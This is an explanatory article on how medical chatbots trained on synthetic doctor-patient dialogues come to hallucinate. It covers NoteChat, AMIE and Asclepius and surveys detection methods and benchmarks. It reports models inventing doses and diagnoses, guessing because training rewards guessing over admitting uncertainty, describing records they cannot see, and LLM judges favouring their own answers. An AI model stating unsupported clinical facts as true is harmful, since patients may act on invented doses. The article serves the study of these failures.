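# Hallucination in medical chatbots trained on synthetic dialogues, and grounding in clinical notes as a remedy

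## Medical chatbots, synthetic dialogues and what counts as a hallucination

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary conversation. Most current ones run on a large language model, which produces text by predicting it piece by piece. To make such a model talk like a doctor, developers need examples of doctors talking to patients, but those conversations are private and hard to obtain. So developers often have one language model write artificial conversations, called synthetic dialogues, and train a second model on them. The first model often works from a clinical note, which is a clinician's written record of a visit or hospital stay.

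Language models also produce fluent statements that are false or that no source supports, and present them as fact. This is usually called hallucination. If the model that writes the dialogues invents a dose or a diagnosis, the model trained on them may learn to do the same, possibly more often. A popular remedy is grounding, which means giving the chatbot a source text, such as the patient's clinical notes, and requiring it to base its answers on that text.

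### How a text predictor becomes a doctor model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. To write an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not look up facts in this process. After "the patient takes metformin", the model is likely to write "500 mg" because many texts continue that way, even if this patient takes a different dose.

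An early mistake can also lead to later ones, because the model always continues genuine text during training but continues its own output in use. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes this snowball effect, in which one wrong token leads to a run of errors. A chatbot that has named the wrong drug, for example, will tend to describe that drug's side effects.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" because training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model tuned to score well will guess. A model can therefore invent clinical facts before it has been trained on any faulty medical dialogues, and finding hallucinations in a finished chatbot does not show that the dialogues caused them.

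Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. The model still learns to predict the next token, and only the examples change. For a doctor model, the examples are conversations and the text to predict is the doctor's next turn. When a language model wrote those examples, researchers call it the teacher and the model trained on them the student.

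### Real conversations, then artificial ones

*ChatDoctor* (2023), one of the first well-known doctor models, is a version of Meta's language model LLaMA fine-tuned on about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and physicians from an online consultation site. Other papers disagree about whether the conversations were real. Wu, Hsu and Lee (2024), in *EHDChat*, state that ChatDoctor used ChatGPT to generate them, but later describe its data as a mixture of medical forums, disease databases and synthetic dialogues. The review *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine* (2023) lists the conversations as real.

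The original paper confirms that the 100,000 exchanges are real. The confusion probably comes from 5,000 ChatGPT-written conversations that the developers released alongside them. Before training ChatDoctor on the medical exchanges, the developers also trained it on 52,000 general instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written for a project named Alpaca. But the bulk of its medical training came from human doctors.

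Real exchanges of this kind are too short to show how a doctor follows up on a patient's answers. *MedDialog*, a collection from the same site and one other, holds 257,454 English consultations, each with one turn from the patient and one from the doctor. In a consulting room, a doctor asks a question, listens and asks another. Training a chatbot to do that requires longer conversations, and privacy law restricts access to those in most places.

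In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) lets hospitals share health records more freely once they have de-identified them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to do this in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under Expert Determination, a specialist analyses the risk that someone could recognise the patient and documents the finding. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify anyone. Both methods leave some risk of identification even when done properly, as a summary of the guidance on JD Supra notes.

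The available collections of medical consultations are small. In their survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) report that the carefully annotated collections that pair a consultation with its note contain tens to a few hundred encounters, all of them primary-care visits. Rare diseases hardly appear, but a language model can write a conversation about any disease on request.

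Google's developers relied heavily on synthetic dialogues to train AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot described in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024). They had AMIE converse with a simulated patient, revised the conversations using automated criticism, and used the results in the next round of fine-tuning. Each round produced 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 medical conditions. Because each version of AMIE learns from dialogues generated with the previous version, it can also learn any errors the automated critic missed.

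AMIE was also trained on transcripts of real consultations, which were flawed too. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) reports that the transcripts were full of interruptions and markers for laughter, while the simulated dialogues often lacked any recommendation to the patient. The developers had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrite the dialogues, so even the real conversations became partly machine-written.

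The developers of Asclepius, a clinical language model, tried to keep invented facts out of its training data, but their precautions reveal little about the finished model. Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model Built on Synthetic Clinical Notes*, began with case reports, the anonymised accounts of single patients that medical journals publish. GPT-3.5 turned each report into a synthetic note resembling a hospital discharge summary, then wrote an instruction about the note and an answer, producing 158,000 such sets. They instructed GPT-3.5 not to include any clinical entity that the case report did not mention, and clinicians checked 50 random samples for each prompt while tuning it.

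The team also trained a second version of the model on 57,000 real discharge summaries. Four clinicians then rated both models' answers to 100 questions that other clinicians had asked about real notes. On a four-point scale, the synthetic-note model averaged 3.03 and the real-note model 3.15, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). This is decent evidence that synthetic notes can produce a useful model, but weak evidence about hallucination, because the scale combines wrong, irrelevant and missing content into one score. Kweon and colleagues say their most important limitation is that they did not study hallucination extensively. Asclepius also answers single questions from professionals about a note, which makes it different from a patient chatbot.

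*Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) still gives scarcity, privacy and control over the content as the reasons for generating dialogues. Its method pairs a patient agent with a doctor agent, then filters the output.

### Unsupported, false and missing

Suppose a patient's note lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, as the only diabetes treatment and gives no dose. The patient asks the chatbot what they are taking. If it answers "metformin 500 mg twice a day", the dose is unsupported by the note, although it is a common dose and may be right. If it answers "insulin", the statement is false because it contradicts the note. A statement can also be false because it contradicts established medical knowledge.

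Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had annotators compare discharge summaries with one section of the hospital record and treat that section as the only source of truth about the patient. Unsupported, contradicted and incorrect facts counted as hallucinations, but general advice such as taking one's medicines as prescribed did not. By this standard, the invented metformin dose is a hallucination even if it happens to be correct.

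This definition also counts some of what human doctors write as hallucination. Hegselmann and colleagues found unsupported facts in summaries written by doctors, and note that these are usually not errors, since a doctor may know something that was recorded elsewhere or never recorded. A model trained to imitate these summaries lacks that knowledge.

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. This includes outdated guidelines and bad reasoning, which a comparison with the clinical note might not catch. The definition could also exclude a dose that is correct by luck but unsupported by the note. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%.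 Definitions cannot explain the whole range, because the models and tasks also differ, but the rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the annotators were told to count.

Counts of hallucination leave out a third kind of error, omission. Suppose the note also records an instruction to stop metformin before a scan next week, and the chatbot replies only "You take metformin." The note supports that reply, but the patient could still be harmed because it leaves out the instruction to stop. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, defines omission as the absence of important clinical information that was in the reference text and is needed for safe care. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also sorts errors into inaccuracy, hallucination and omission.

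Omissions can be as common as hallucinations. In a study of stroke treatment advice, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a single model had an omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6%. A group of cooperating models had lower rates of both, at 24.5% and 20.6%. But reducing hallucinations does not always reduce omissions. When Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned the training summaries for one model, its hallucinations fell by about two-fifths while the number of missing key facts barely changed. A chatbot can also hallucinate less by saying less, but it may then leave out something important, such as a warning about a scan.

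### From the note to the patient

An error that starts in synthetic data has to travel along a chain:

clinical note → synthetic dialogue → doctor model → answer to a patient

In the first step, the teacher model turns the note into a conversation. Apartsin and Aperstein say that the source fixes the facts and the generator only puts them into words, but in practice the generator can still introduce errors. *EMSDialog* (2026) presents 4,414 synthetic emergency conversations written from ambulance care reports, using two rule-based checkers and a cycle of critique and revision. The paper still warns that plausible but clinically incorrect details can remain, and that models trained on the set could give unsafe recommendations. It does not measure the effect on a trained model.

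Some invention at this stage is deliberate, because notes are terse and a believable conversation needs details they leave out. *NoteChat* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which generates dialogues from notes and case reports, distinguishes "reasonable imagination" from hallucination. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some hallucinations may even be appropriate in synthetic data, since they can imitate the noise of real records and help with testing.

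This seems right for testing software, because an invented patient cannot take the wrong dose. Training is different, because the student model is rewarded for reproducing the doctor's turn, including any made-up dose. If the student's input contains the conversation but not the note, it cannot work out the dose, so training reinforces stating a plausible one. This is true even if the note did contain the dose. Only experiments can show how strong this effect is in practice.

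Inheritance means that the student model reproduces the kinds of errors found in its training text, while amplification means that after training it makes errors more often than that text does. If 5% of the doctor's turns in the training dialogues contain an invented dose and the student invents one in 5% of its answers, that looks like inheritance, whereas a rate of 12% would be amplification. The model's rate before fine-tuning also matters, since it may already have been inventing doses. A clean comparison would fine-tune one copy of the model on faulty dialogues and another on corrected dialogues.

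Most of the studies that Apartsin and Aperstein survey test their models on synthetic text as well. If the same teacher model wrote both the training and the test material, an error the chatbot learned from the teacher can be marked correct. No published study appears to trace an error from the teacher through the synthetic dialogues to the chatbot and then try grounding on the same chatbot, so the evidence for each step has to come from separate studies.

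A source text can be supplied when the teacher writes the dialogue, as with the case reports behind Asclepius, or when the doctor model answers a question. Wu and colleagues did both for EHDChat, a chatbot meant to be more empathetic. They gave the teacher 4,223 entries on diseases and 3,229 on drugs to write from, and later gave the finished chatbot retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for relevant passages and places them in the model's input before it answers. *ChatDoctor* already had an early form of RAG that drew on Wikipedia and a disease database. Correcting the dialogues doesn't fix errors the model learned in pre-training, but a source supplied when the model answers can help with those if the model uses it.

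It also matters which text the system supplies, because the patient's notes guard against errors about the patient and a medical reference guards against errors about medicine. A drug handbook will confirm that 500 mg twice a day is an ordinary dose of metformin, which makes the invented dose look more plausible without showing that this patient takes it. Kim and colleagues include an example of the reverse case, in which a model was asked about suspected Lyme disease in a woman 28 weeks pregnant and recommended tetracycline, when amoxicillin is the safe treatment. The model had been told about the pregnancy but needed a medical guideline to get the treatment right.

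Another of their examples requires both the clinical notes and a drug reference. The model prescribes amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy, and any drug reference lists amoxicillin as a penicillin. A system that receives only one of these texts has to supply the other fact from its training.

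## How fabricated clinical facts are detected and counted

To detect a fabricated fact, researchers compare the model's text with another source, such as a doctor's version of the same text, the patient's note or a medical reference. Methods range from comparing words, which takes the least work, to comparing individual claims, which is the most exact. Several widely used methods would miss the invented dose in the earlier example, where the note listed metformin without a dose and the chatbot answered "500 mg twice a day".

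### Matching words and concepts

ROUGE, long a standard score for machine-written summaries, measures how many words or runs of words a text shares with a human-written reference. If the reference is "You take metformin 500 mg twice a day", a version with 850 in place of 500 shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.875 on single-word ROUGE, although the dose is wrong. "Your diabetes medicine is Glucophage, one 500 mg tablet morning and evening" describes the same treatment using a brand name, but it shares only "500" and "mg" and scores 0.2. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) cite this weakness with synonyms and abbreviations as a reason to avoid such scores. BERTScore compares numerical representations of meaning rather than words, which helps with synonyms, but it doesn't use the medical knowledge needed to separate harmless differences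 from dangerous ones.

Overlap scores can also mislead when the reference text contains unsupported details. Hegselmann and colleagues compared patient summaries from several models with summaries written by doctors. LED, an older model they had trained on 20,942 of the doctors' summaries, scored 28.87 out of 100 on a version of ROUGE, while GPT-4, given no examples, scored 22.34. But when two medical experts rated 20 summaries from each model, GPT-4 did better on consistency with the hospital record and on all four other qualities. LED had learned to write like the doctors, including their unsupported details, which raised its ROUGE score. A doctor model's inherited errors would likewise raise its overlap score if the teacher model that wrote its training dialogues also wrote the test dialogues.

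A somewhat better method reduces each text to its medical concepts. Software such as MedCAT finds the diseases, drugs and procedures in a text and links them to entries in a catalogue of medical terms, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" count as one concept. Let N be the set of concepts in the note and D the set in the dialogue. Then:

precision = (concepts in both N and D) / (concepts in D)

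recall = (concepts in both N and D) / (concepts in N)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the dialogue adds concepts that the note lacks, and recall falls when it omits some of the note's concepts. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Suppose the note contains eight concepts: diabetes, metformin, hypertension, lisinopril, penicillin allergy, cough, fever and chest X-ray. The dialogue mentions diabetes, metformin, hypertension, cough, fever and asthma. Five of these six concepts, all but asthma, are in the note, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Recall is 5/8, or 0.63, and F1 is 0.71.

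Leaving out the penicillin allergy lowers this dialogue's score no more than leaving out the X-ray. An invented metformin dose doesn't lower the score at all, because metformin is in both texts. Simple concept matching would also give full credit to a dialogue in which the patient denies having a fever, even if the other text reports one.

Hegselmann and colleagues tested concept matching as a hallucination detector, flagging every concept that appeared in a summary but not in the source, and compared the flags with what experts had marked. On doctor-written summaries, 7.4% of the flags were right (precision) and the software found 16.4% of what the experts had marked (recall), for an F1 of 10.2 out of 100. On model-written summaries, F1 was 5.8. The software found 29% of the unsupported conditions in the doctors' summaries but only 3% of the unsupported times, since a phrase like "for the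 next six weeks" isn't a medical concept. GPT-4, given the experts' own instructions, did clearly better, with F1 scores of 20.4 and 16.2 on the two sets, but still found only about a fifth of what the experts had marked.

### Expert annotation

The experts in that study followed a written protocol. They marked the shortest run of words that contained an error, with one error per mark, and gave each mark one of eleven labels. Nine labels cover unsupported details: condition, procedure, medication, time, location, number, name, word and other. The remaining two cover facts that contradict the source and facts that contradict medical knowledge.

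A pacemaker rate missing from the source counts as an unsupported number. Telling a patient who has just had a seizure that driving is fine counts as an incorrect fact. The invented metformin dose would count as an unsupported medication, because that label includes doses.

Two sixth-year medical students labelled the summaries separately and then agreed on a final list. They found 286 hallucinations in 100 summaries by doctors and 114 in 100 summaries by models. Unsupported details made up 271 of the doctors' hallucinations and 107 of the models', and no hallucination contradicted medical knowledge. Nearly all of them might therefore be true. The doctors could draw on knowledge from outside the source text, so their higher total is not good evidence that they invent more than models do.

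Even this careful count is uncertain, because both students had independently spotted only 59% of the hallucinations on the final list for the model-written summaries. The method is also too slow for a training set of 100,000 dialogues, since each summary took an expert 12 to 18 minutes.

The protocol counts a wrong adjective and a wrong drug as one error each. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) also graded errors by harm. They had a language model write notes from 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations in each of 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript and looked for relevant statements that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it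 could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and the team then graded the major errors by severity of risk.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these were major. Of all the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were errors of negation. Major hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan, where a patient is most likely to act on them. The models also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Of these omissions, 286 (17%) were major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations, so counting only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

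The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 in an experiment that used a structured prompt and no extraction step.

### Checking claim by claim

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated the kind of check that a clinician makes by looking through a patient's chart. Their system works in four steps:

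1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, which are short sentences that each state one thing.
2. The same model splits the patient's notes into facts, which the system stores in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions, with the date and type of the note they came from.
4. The language model reads the claim and the retrieved facts, labels the claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a reason.

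One summary, for example, stated that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". According to the retrieved nursing notes, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure, so the verdict was Not Supported. Concept matching would probably have missed this error, since the patient was intubated and did have septic shock, and only the link between them was wrong.

The team tested VeriFact on two accounts of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a doctor and one by a language model. They split the accounts into 13,290 statements, some atomic claims and some whole sentences. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, and a majority vote or a discussion decided the final label. On the language model's text, VeriFact matched the final labels for 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with one another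 on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences.

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the comparison favours VeriFact, because it was measured against the clinicians' majority vote, which removes individual slips, while clinicians were measured against each other. A single clinician would probably also agree more with the majority than with another clinician.

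Overall agreement is also high because most statements in the model's summaries were supported and easy to confirm. Among the atomic claims that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported, clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting claims this way lowers agreement by design, but almost no agreement remained after correcting for chance. Clinicians' labels are therefore a weak standard for these claims, which matter most when counting hallucinations.

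VeriFact can also go wrong at each step. When it split up a sentence listing several tests and findings, it produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan can't show. If the search misses the relevant note, a true claim looks unsupported. Agreement with clinicians was still improving when the system reached its limit of 50 retrieved facts. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including mistakes that a doctor has since corrected elsewhere. It can't detect omissions, because it checks only what the text contains.

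*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* uses the same procedure but checks each claim against passages from medical texts instead of the patient's record, and rewrites the claims that fail.

### Language models as judges

The last step of VeriFact uses an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's statements. Judges are popular because they are fast. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which a judge rated summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. The judge's scores agreed well with the physicians' (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they measured overall quality, not the number of invented facts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that judges can be biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position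 and answers they wrote themselves. The bias towards their own answers matters for synthetic dialogues because developers may use one model as both teacher and judge.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to check. Many medical benchmarks give it a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors in answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had a judge score each answer with and without the error. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered answers and concluded in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change diagnosis or treatment. Even so, the judge most often gave both versions the same score. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, the original answer scored higher in 59.9% of pairs, counting each tie as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wrong doses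 were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, since a rubric's writer cannot list every wrong dose in advance.

Farrow and colleagues then took 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied and checked the answers claim by claim with web-style searches. The checker picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may be correct. Until someone checks them, a count from this method could be far too high.

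### Benchmarks for detectors

Researchers can test detectors on false statements they have generated themselves, because they already know which statements are false. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 medical questions, each with a true and a false answer. The questions and true answers came from PubMedQA, a collection based on research abstracts. Given the question, true answer and source text, the language model Qwen2.5-14B wrote a false answer of similar length. Three other models then tried to pick the true answer without seeing the source. The false answer passed if it fooled at least one of them, and counted as hard if it fooled all three. A separate check removed false answers that only reworded the true one. When repeated attempts failed, the team kept the false answer closest to the true one.

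Pandit and colleagues report that general models detect fabricated answers better than medically fine-tuned ones. They compared nine general models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, with four medical models: OpenBioLLM, BioMistral, UltraMedical and Med42. They left the larger GPT-4o out of the averages.

| Average F1 on MedHallu | Without source text | With source text | Hard answers, without source text |
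|---|---|---|---|
| Nine general models | 0.533 | 0.784 | 0.412 |
| Four medical models | 0.522 | 0.660 | 0.449 |

Without the source text, the gap between general and medical models is tiny, and the medical models do slightly better on hard answers. UltraMedical scored 0.619, while Llama 3.1 8B, the general model it derives from, scored 0.522. All of these scores are poor, since a detector that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.667 if half the answers are false. The gap is larger when the models can read the source, partly because OpenBioLLM's score fell from 0.484 to 0.424 with the extra text. The other three averaged 0.739. The evidence that medical fine-tuning harms detection is thin, but it suggests that some medical models have become worse at using a text they are given, which would be a serious weakness in a chatbot that relies on grounding.

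MedHallu is also a poor test for invented doses. Of its false answers, 76% result from misreading the question, and only 0.5% contain fabricated methods or evidence.

Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025), in *MedHal*, made a much larger set of 828,974 statements by altering existing medical collections. They turned wrong options from exam questions into statements and swapped details such as medications between patient records. They also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite one sentence of a summary so that it contradicted the source. Two doctoral students in medical fields checked 400 statements and judged 91.3% of the labels correct on average.

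On this set, Llama 3 8B scored 0.70, while two medical models built on it scored 0.67 and 0.41. These scores average the F1 for true and for false statements, so a model cannot score well by flagging everything. The result agrees with MedHallu, but on the model-written summaries from Hegselmann and colleagues, the two medical models scored higher, at 0.62 and 0.54, than Llama 3 8B, at 0.50.

Training on artificial errors had similarly uneven results. After fine-tuning on MedHal, Llama 3 8B reached 0.90 on that benchmark and 0.98 on clinical notes in which medical students had planted errors. It scored only 0.63 on the Hegselmann summaries and 0.52 on another set of errors that models had made on their own. A detector can evidently learn to recognise planted errors without getting much better at finding models' own errors.

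These medical models are now old. Warner and colleagues tested six newer medical models in 2026, including Baichuan-M3 and MedGemma, and found that they generally beat comparable general-purpose models on medical tasks. Those tasks mostly test question answering and reasoning about cases, so the result doesn't show whether newer medical models are also better at detecting hallucinations.

### Why rates from different studies are hard to compare

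The hallucination rate depends on the unit researchers count. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences, which is 1.47% of all sentences, or 0.42 per note. If each was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained one. Splitting sentences into claims changes the rate again. If a sentence contains four claims and one of them is a wrong dose, the error rate is 100% by sentence and 25% by claim.

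Whether a statement counts as fabricated also depends on which text it is checked against. Suppose a chatbot says a patient takes metformin "500 mg twice a day." If today's note gives no dose but a clinic letter from last year does, the statement is unsupported by the note but may be supported by the full record. VeriFact's verdicts matched clinicians' more closely when it searched a patient's whole record than when it searched only the current hospital stay.

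The judge's instructions can matter even more. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) twice counted the hallucinations in notes that a language model wrote from 100 consultations. The first judge was instructed to flag anything that nobody had explicitly said, and the resulting rate was 35.2%. The second could accept synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, and could look up terms in medical databases. This lowered the rate to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators. Similar averages don't prove that the second judge and the humans flagged the same claims. The team also changed the instructions and added the databases at the same time, so the effect of each is unknown.

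Much of the disputed material was ordinary clinical reasoning. For example, if a patient described burning stomach pain and frequent antacid use, and the note suggested a likely ulcer, the strict judge would count that as a hallucination and the lenient one would not. Both judges would count an invented metformin dose, because even the lenient one had to flag any dose that had no equivalent in the conversation.

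## Inspections of synthetic dialogues: what the training data gets wrong

If doctor models inherit errors from their training dialogues, some of those errors should be visible in the dialogues. NoteChat is a good set to inspect because Wang and colleagues published the prompts used to generate it, scored its dialogues against human ones, asked medical practitioners what was wrong with the synthetic dialogues, and trained a doctor model on them. Most of this evidence concerns the step from clinical note to synthetic dialogue, and much less of it concerns what the doctor model then hallucinates.

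### How NoteChat turns a note into a conversation

NoteChat starts from a clinical note or a published case report and uses GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, at every stage:

1. Software extracts the medical concepts from the note, and the model drafts a dialogue around them. The order of the concepts in the draft becomes a checklist, and the pipeline discards the draft.
2. Two copies of the model play the doctor and the patient. Both can read the note. After each round, the program crosses off the concepts that have come up.
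3. The model rewrites the whole conversation twice, following ten rules that human experts drew up. Patients should speak plainly, for example, and every concept on the list must appear.

The checklist mainly prevents omissions. When the developers removed it, the dialogues lost so much content that human evaluators preferred GPT-4's dialogues in 62% of comparisons. The checklist does little to keep out invented facts. The doctor's prompt forbids treatments that are not in the note and requires doses to match it, but Wang and colleagues describe no program that checks whether the output follows these rules. The same model also corrects its own dialogues in the rewriting stage, and Apartsin and Aperstein warn that a critic that misses the same errors as the generator may approve them.

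### Why low concept precision is not a fabrication rate

Wang and colleagues tested the pipeline on 20 notes from MTS-Dialog, which pairs notes with human-written conversations. They compared the medical concepts in each machine-written dialogue with those in the human one. Precision is the share of medical concepts in the machine-written dialogue that also appear in the human one. They also used single-word ROUGE to measure how much each dialogue's wording overlapped with the note.

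| Dialogues written by | Concept precision | Concept recall | Word overlap with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67.54 | 35.75 | 43.73 |
| GPT-4 | 71.46 | 45.69 | 52.70 |
| NoteChat | 48.23 | 51.23 | 37.24 |
| Humans | – | – | 35.29 |

The 48.23 comes from comparing NoteChat's dialogue with the human one, whose writer may have left things out, so it doesn't mean that NoteChat made up half of its medical content. Suppose a note lists diabetes, metformin and a penicillin allergy, and the human dialogue skips the allergy. A machine dialogue that mentions the allergy loses as much precision as one that invents asthma, even though the note supports the allergy.

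NoteChat's dialogues also contain more concepts than GPT-4's. The published scores are averages, so the figures here are rough. For every 100 concepts in a human dialogue, the scores imply that NoteChat's version contains about 106, of which 51 match, and GPT-4's contains about 64, of which 46 match. That leaves about 55 unmatched concepts for NoteChat and 18 for GPT-4. Some will have come from the note, some will be the additions that Wang and colleagues defend as reasonable imagination, and some may be fabrications. Nobody sorted them into these groups, although comparing them with the note would have answered much of the question.

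The choice of reference seems to matter a lot. *EMSDialog* later ran the NoteChat pipeline on ambulance records with a newer model, and an emergency professional compared the concepts with the source record instead of a human dialogue. Precision was 80.12, compared with 48.23 originally. The records and the model had also changed, so the new figure can't replace the original, but it makes a fabrication rate of one half look unlikely.

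### What medical practitioners objected to

Wang and colleagues also interviewed four licensed physicians and a medical student with hospital experience. They generally preferred NoteChat's dialogues to GPT-4's and considered both more factual than ChatGPT's. They complained mostly about which speaker said what, and when.

They objected mainly that synthetic conversations contain too much of the note. Much of what a note records, such as laboratory results and exact doses, never came up in the real conversation. One note listed a combined vildagliptin and metformin tablet, 50/1000 mg twice a day, and two other medicines. The patient in GPT-4's dialogue recites all three with their strengths, while the one in NoteChat's only names them.

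Patients also sounded too professional. One patient written by GPT-4 explained what MRI scans had shown with the neck in three different positions. Dense summary sentences from the note appeared whole in a single turn, though a real doctor would have gathered the same facts over several questions. Some doctors written by GPT-4 opened the visit by reciting a history the patient had not yet given.

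NoteChat deals with some of this by moving facts from the patient to the doctor. Its rewriting prompt bars patients from mentioning doses and requires the doctor to state all the numbers and medical concepts in the note. This makes the patients more believable, but the doctor's turns are what a doctor model learns to produce. The published averages for turn length and density of medical terms imply that roughly three-quarters of a NoteChat dialogue's medical terms are in the doctor's turns. As a result, the model can be trained to state a dose that nobody would have said aloud.

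### The doctor model trained on these dialogues

To test whether the dialogues were useful for training, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of LLaMA2-7B, a small model from Meta, each on 10,000 dialogues from ChatGPT, GPT-4 or NoteChat. They trained the models to predict only the doctor's words. The models then wrote the doctor's next turn in human-written conversations. GPT-4 compared their replies, given the conversation so far and the real doctor's reply, and ranked the NoteChat-trained model highest.

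This ranking is weak evidence about hallucination. GPT-4 was asked which reply it preferred without being given the note, and nobody counted false or unsupported facts, so it could still have preferred a fluent reply with an invented dose.

The developers warn that a doctor model trained on their data may give inaccurate answers. They add that it may hallucinate or overtreat patients with common diseases, because case reports usually describe unusual conditions. They had told ChatGPT to skip exceptionally rare cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even if every dialogue matched its case report perfectly, the model could still learn that a headache tends to lead to a rare diagnosis.

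### Reading from records the model cannot see

One NoteChat dialogue suggests another way accurate training data could teach a model to fabricate. The note describes a woman admitted with a gallstone, an inflamed gallbladder, pancreatitis and septic shock. In the dialogue, the doctor asks for her medical records, she hands them over, and the doctor reads out her diagnoses. The doctor's statement is correct, but the contents of the records appear nowhere in the conversation before the doctor recites them.

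What a student learns from this depends on its input. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the model gives low probability to the words in the training text. If the input contains only the conversation, the loss is:

loss without the note = − Σ log p(doctor's words | conversation so far)

The sum runs over the tokens in the doctor's turns, and the bar means "given". If developers put the note in the input as well, it becomes:

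loss with the note = − Σ log p(doctor's words | note, conversation so far)

Suppose the records show gallstones in 40% of the training dialogues that reach this point in the same way. With the note as input, the model can learn to copy the diagnosis. If it gives "gallstones" a probability of 0.95 when the note lists them, that word adds 0.05 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Without the note, the model's average loss is lowest when it matches the frequencies and gives "gallstones" a probability of 0.4, which adds 0.92 to the loss whenever gallstones are the right diagnosis.

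The model could avoid guessing by replying that it can't see any records. But the doctor in the training dialogues never says this, so shifting probability to that reply raises the loss. The model minimizes the loss by naming diagnoses about as often as they occur in the data. If a real patient later typed "here are my records" without attaching anything, this training would encourage the model to describe records it can't see.

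This argument is inferred from the form of the loss and has not been tested here by experiment on NoteChat. Wang and colleagues say that the doctor's turns were the training targets, but don't say whether the input included the note. Their evaluation showed GPT-4 the conversation without the note, which is consistent with a conversation-only input but doesn't prove it.

At least one project appears to have trained a model without the notes. Oomen (2025), in *Enhancing Medical Dialogue Systems*, fine-tuned the medical model BioMistral on 850 NoteChat dialogues. Oomen formatted each dialogue as a standard opening instruction followed by the patient's and doctor's turns, and describes no note in the input. The fine-tuned model gave more helpful answers than the original, but a model can become more helpful in conversation and also more likely to make claims it has no basis for.

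NoteChat's prompts probably make such turns common. The rewriting prompt includes handing over records as an example to follow. The doctor's prompt allows the doctor to fill gaps in the patient's account from the note, but only by introducing the information with "I guess..." and never mentioning the record. The student model is therefore trained on dialogues in which the doctor's guesses are remarkably accurate, with no sign that they came from a document.

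The details a doctor adds are a problem when nobody could infer them from the conversation, such as last year's test result or the dose of a tablet. Working out a likely diagnosis from symptoms is acceptable, because developers want the model to learn that skill.

If the training input includes the note, the chatbot is no longer trained to guess facts the note contains, but it then also needs a note when patients use it. Where no note will be available, developers could exclude unsupported words from the loss, or write the contents of the records into the conversation before the doctor refers to them.

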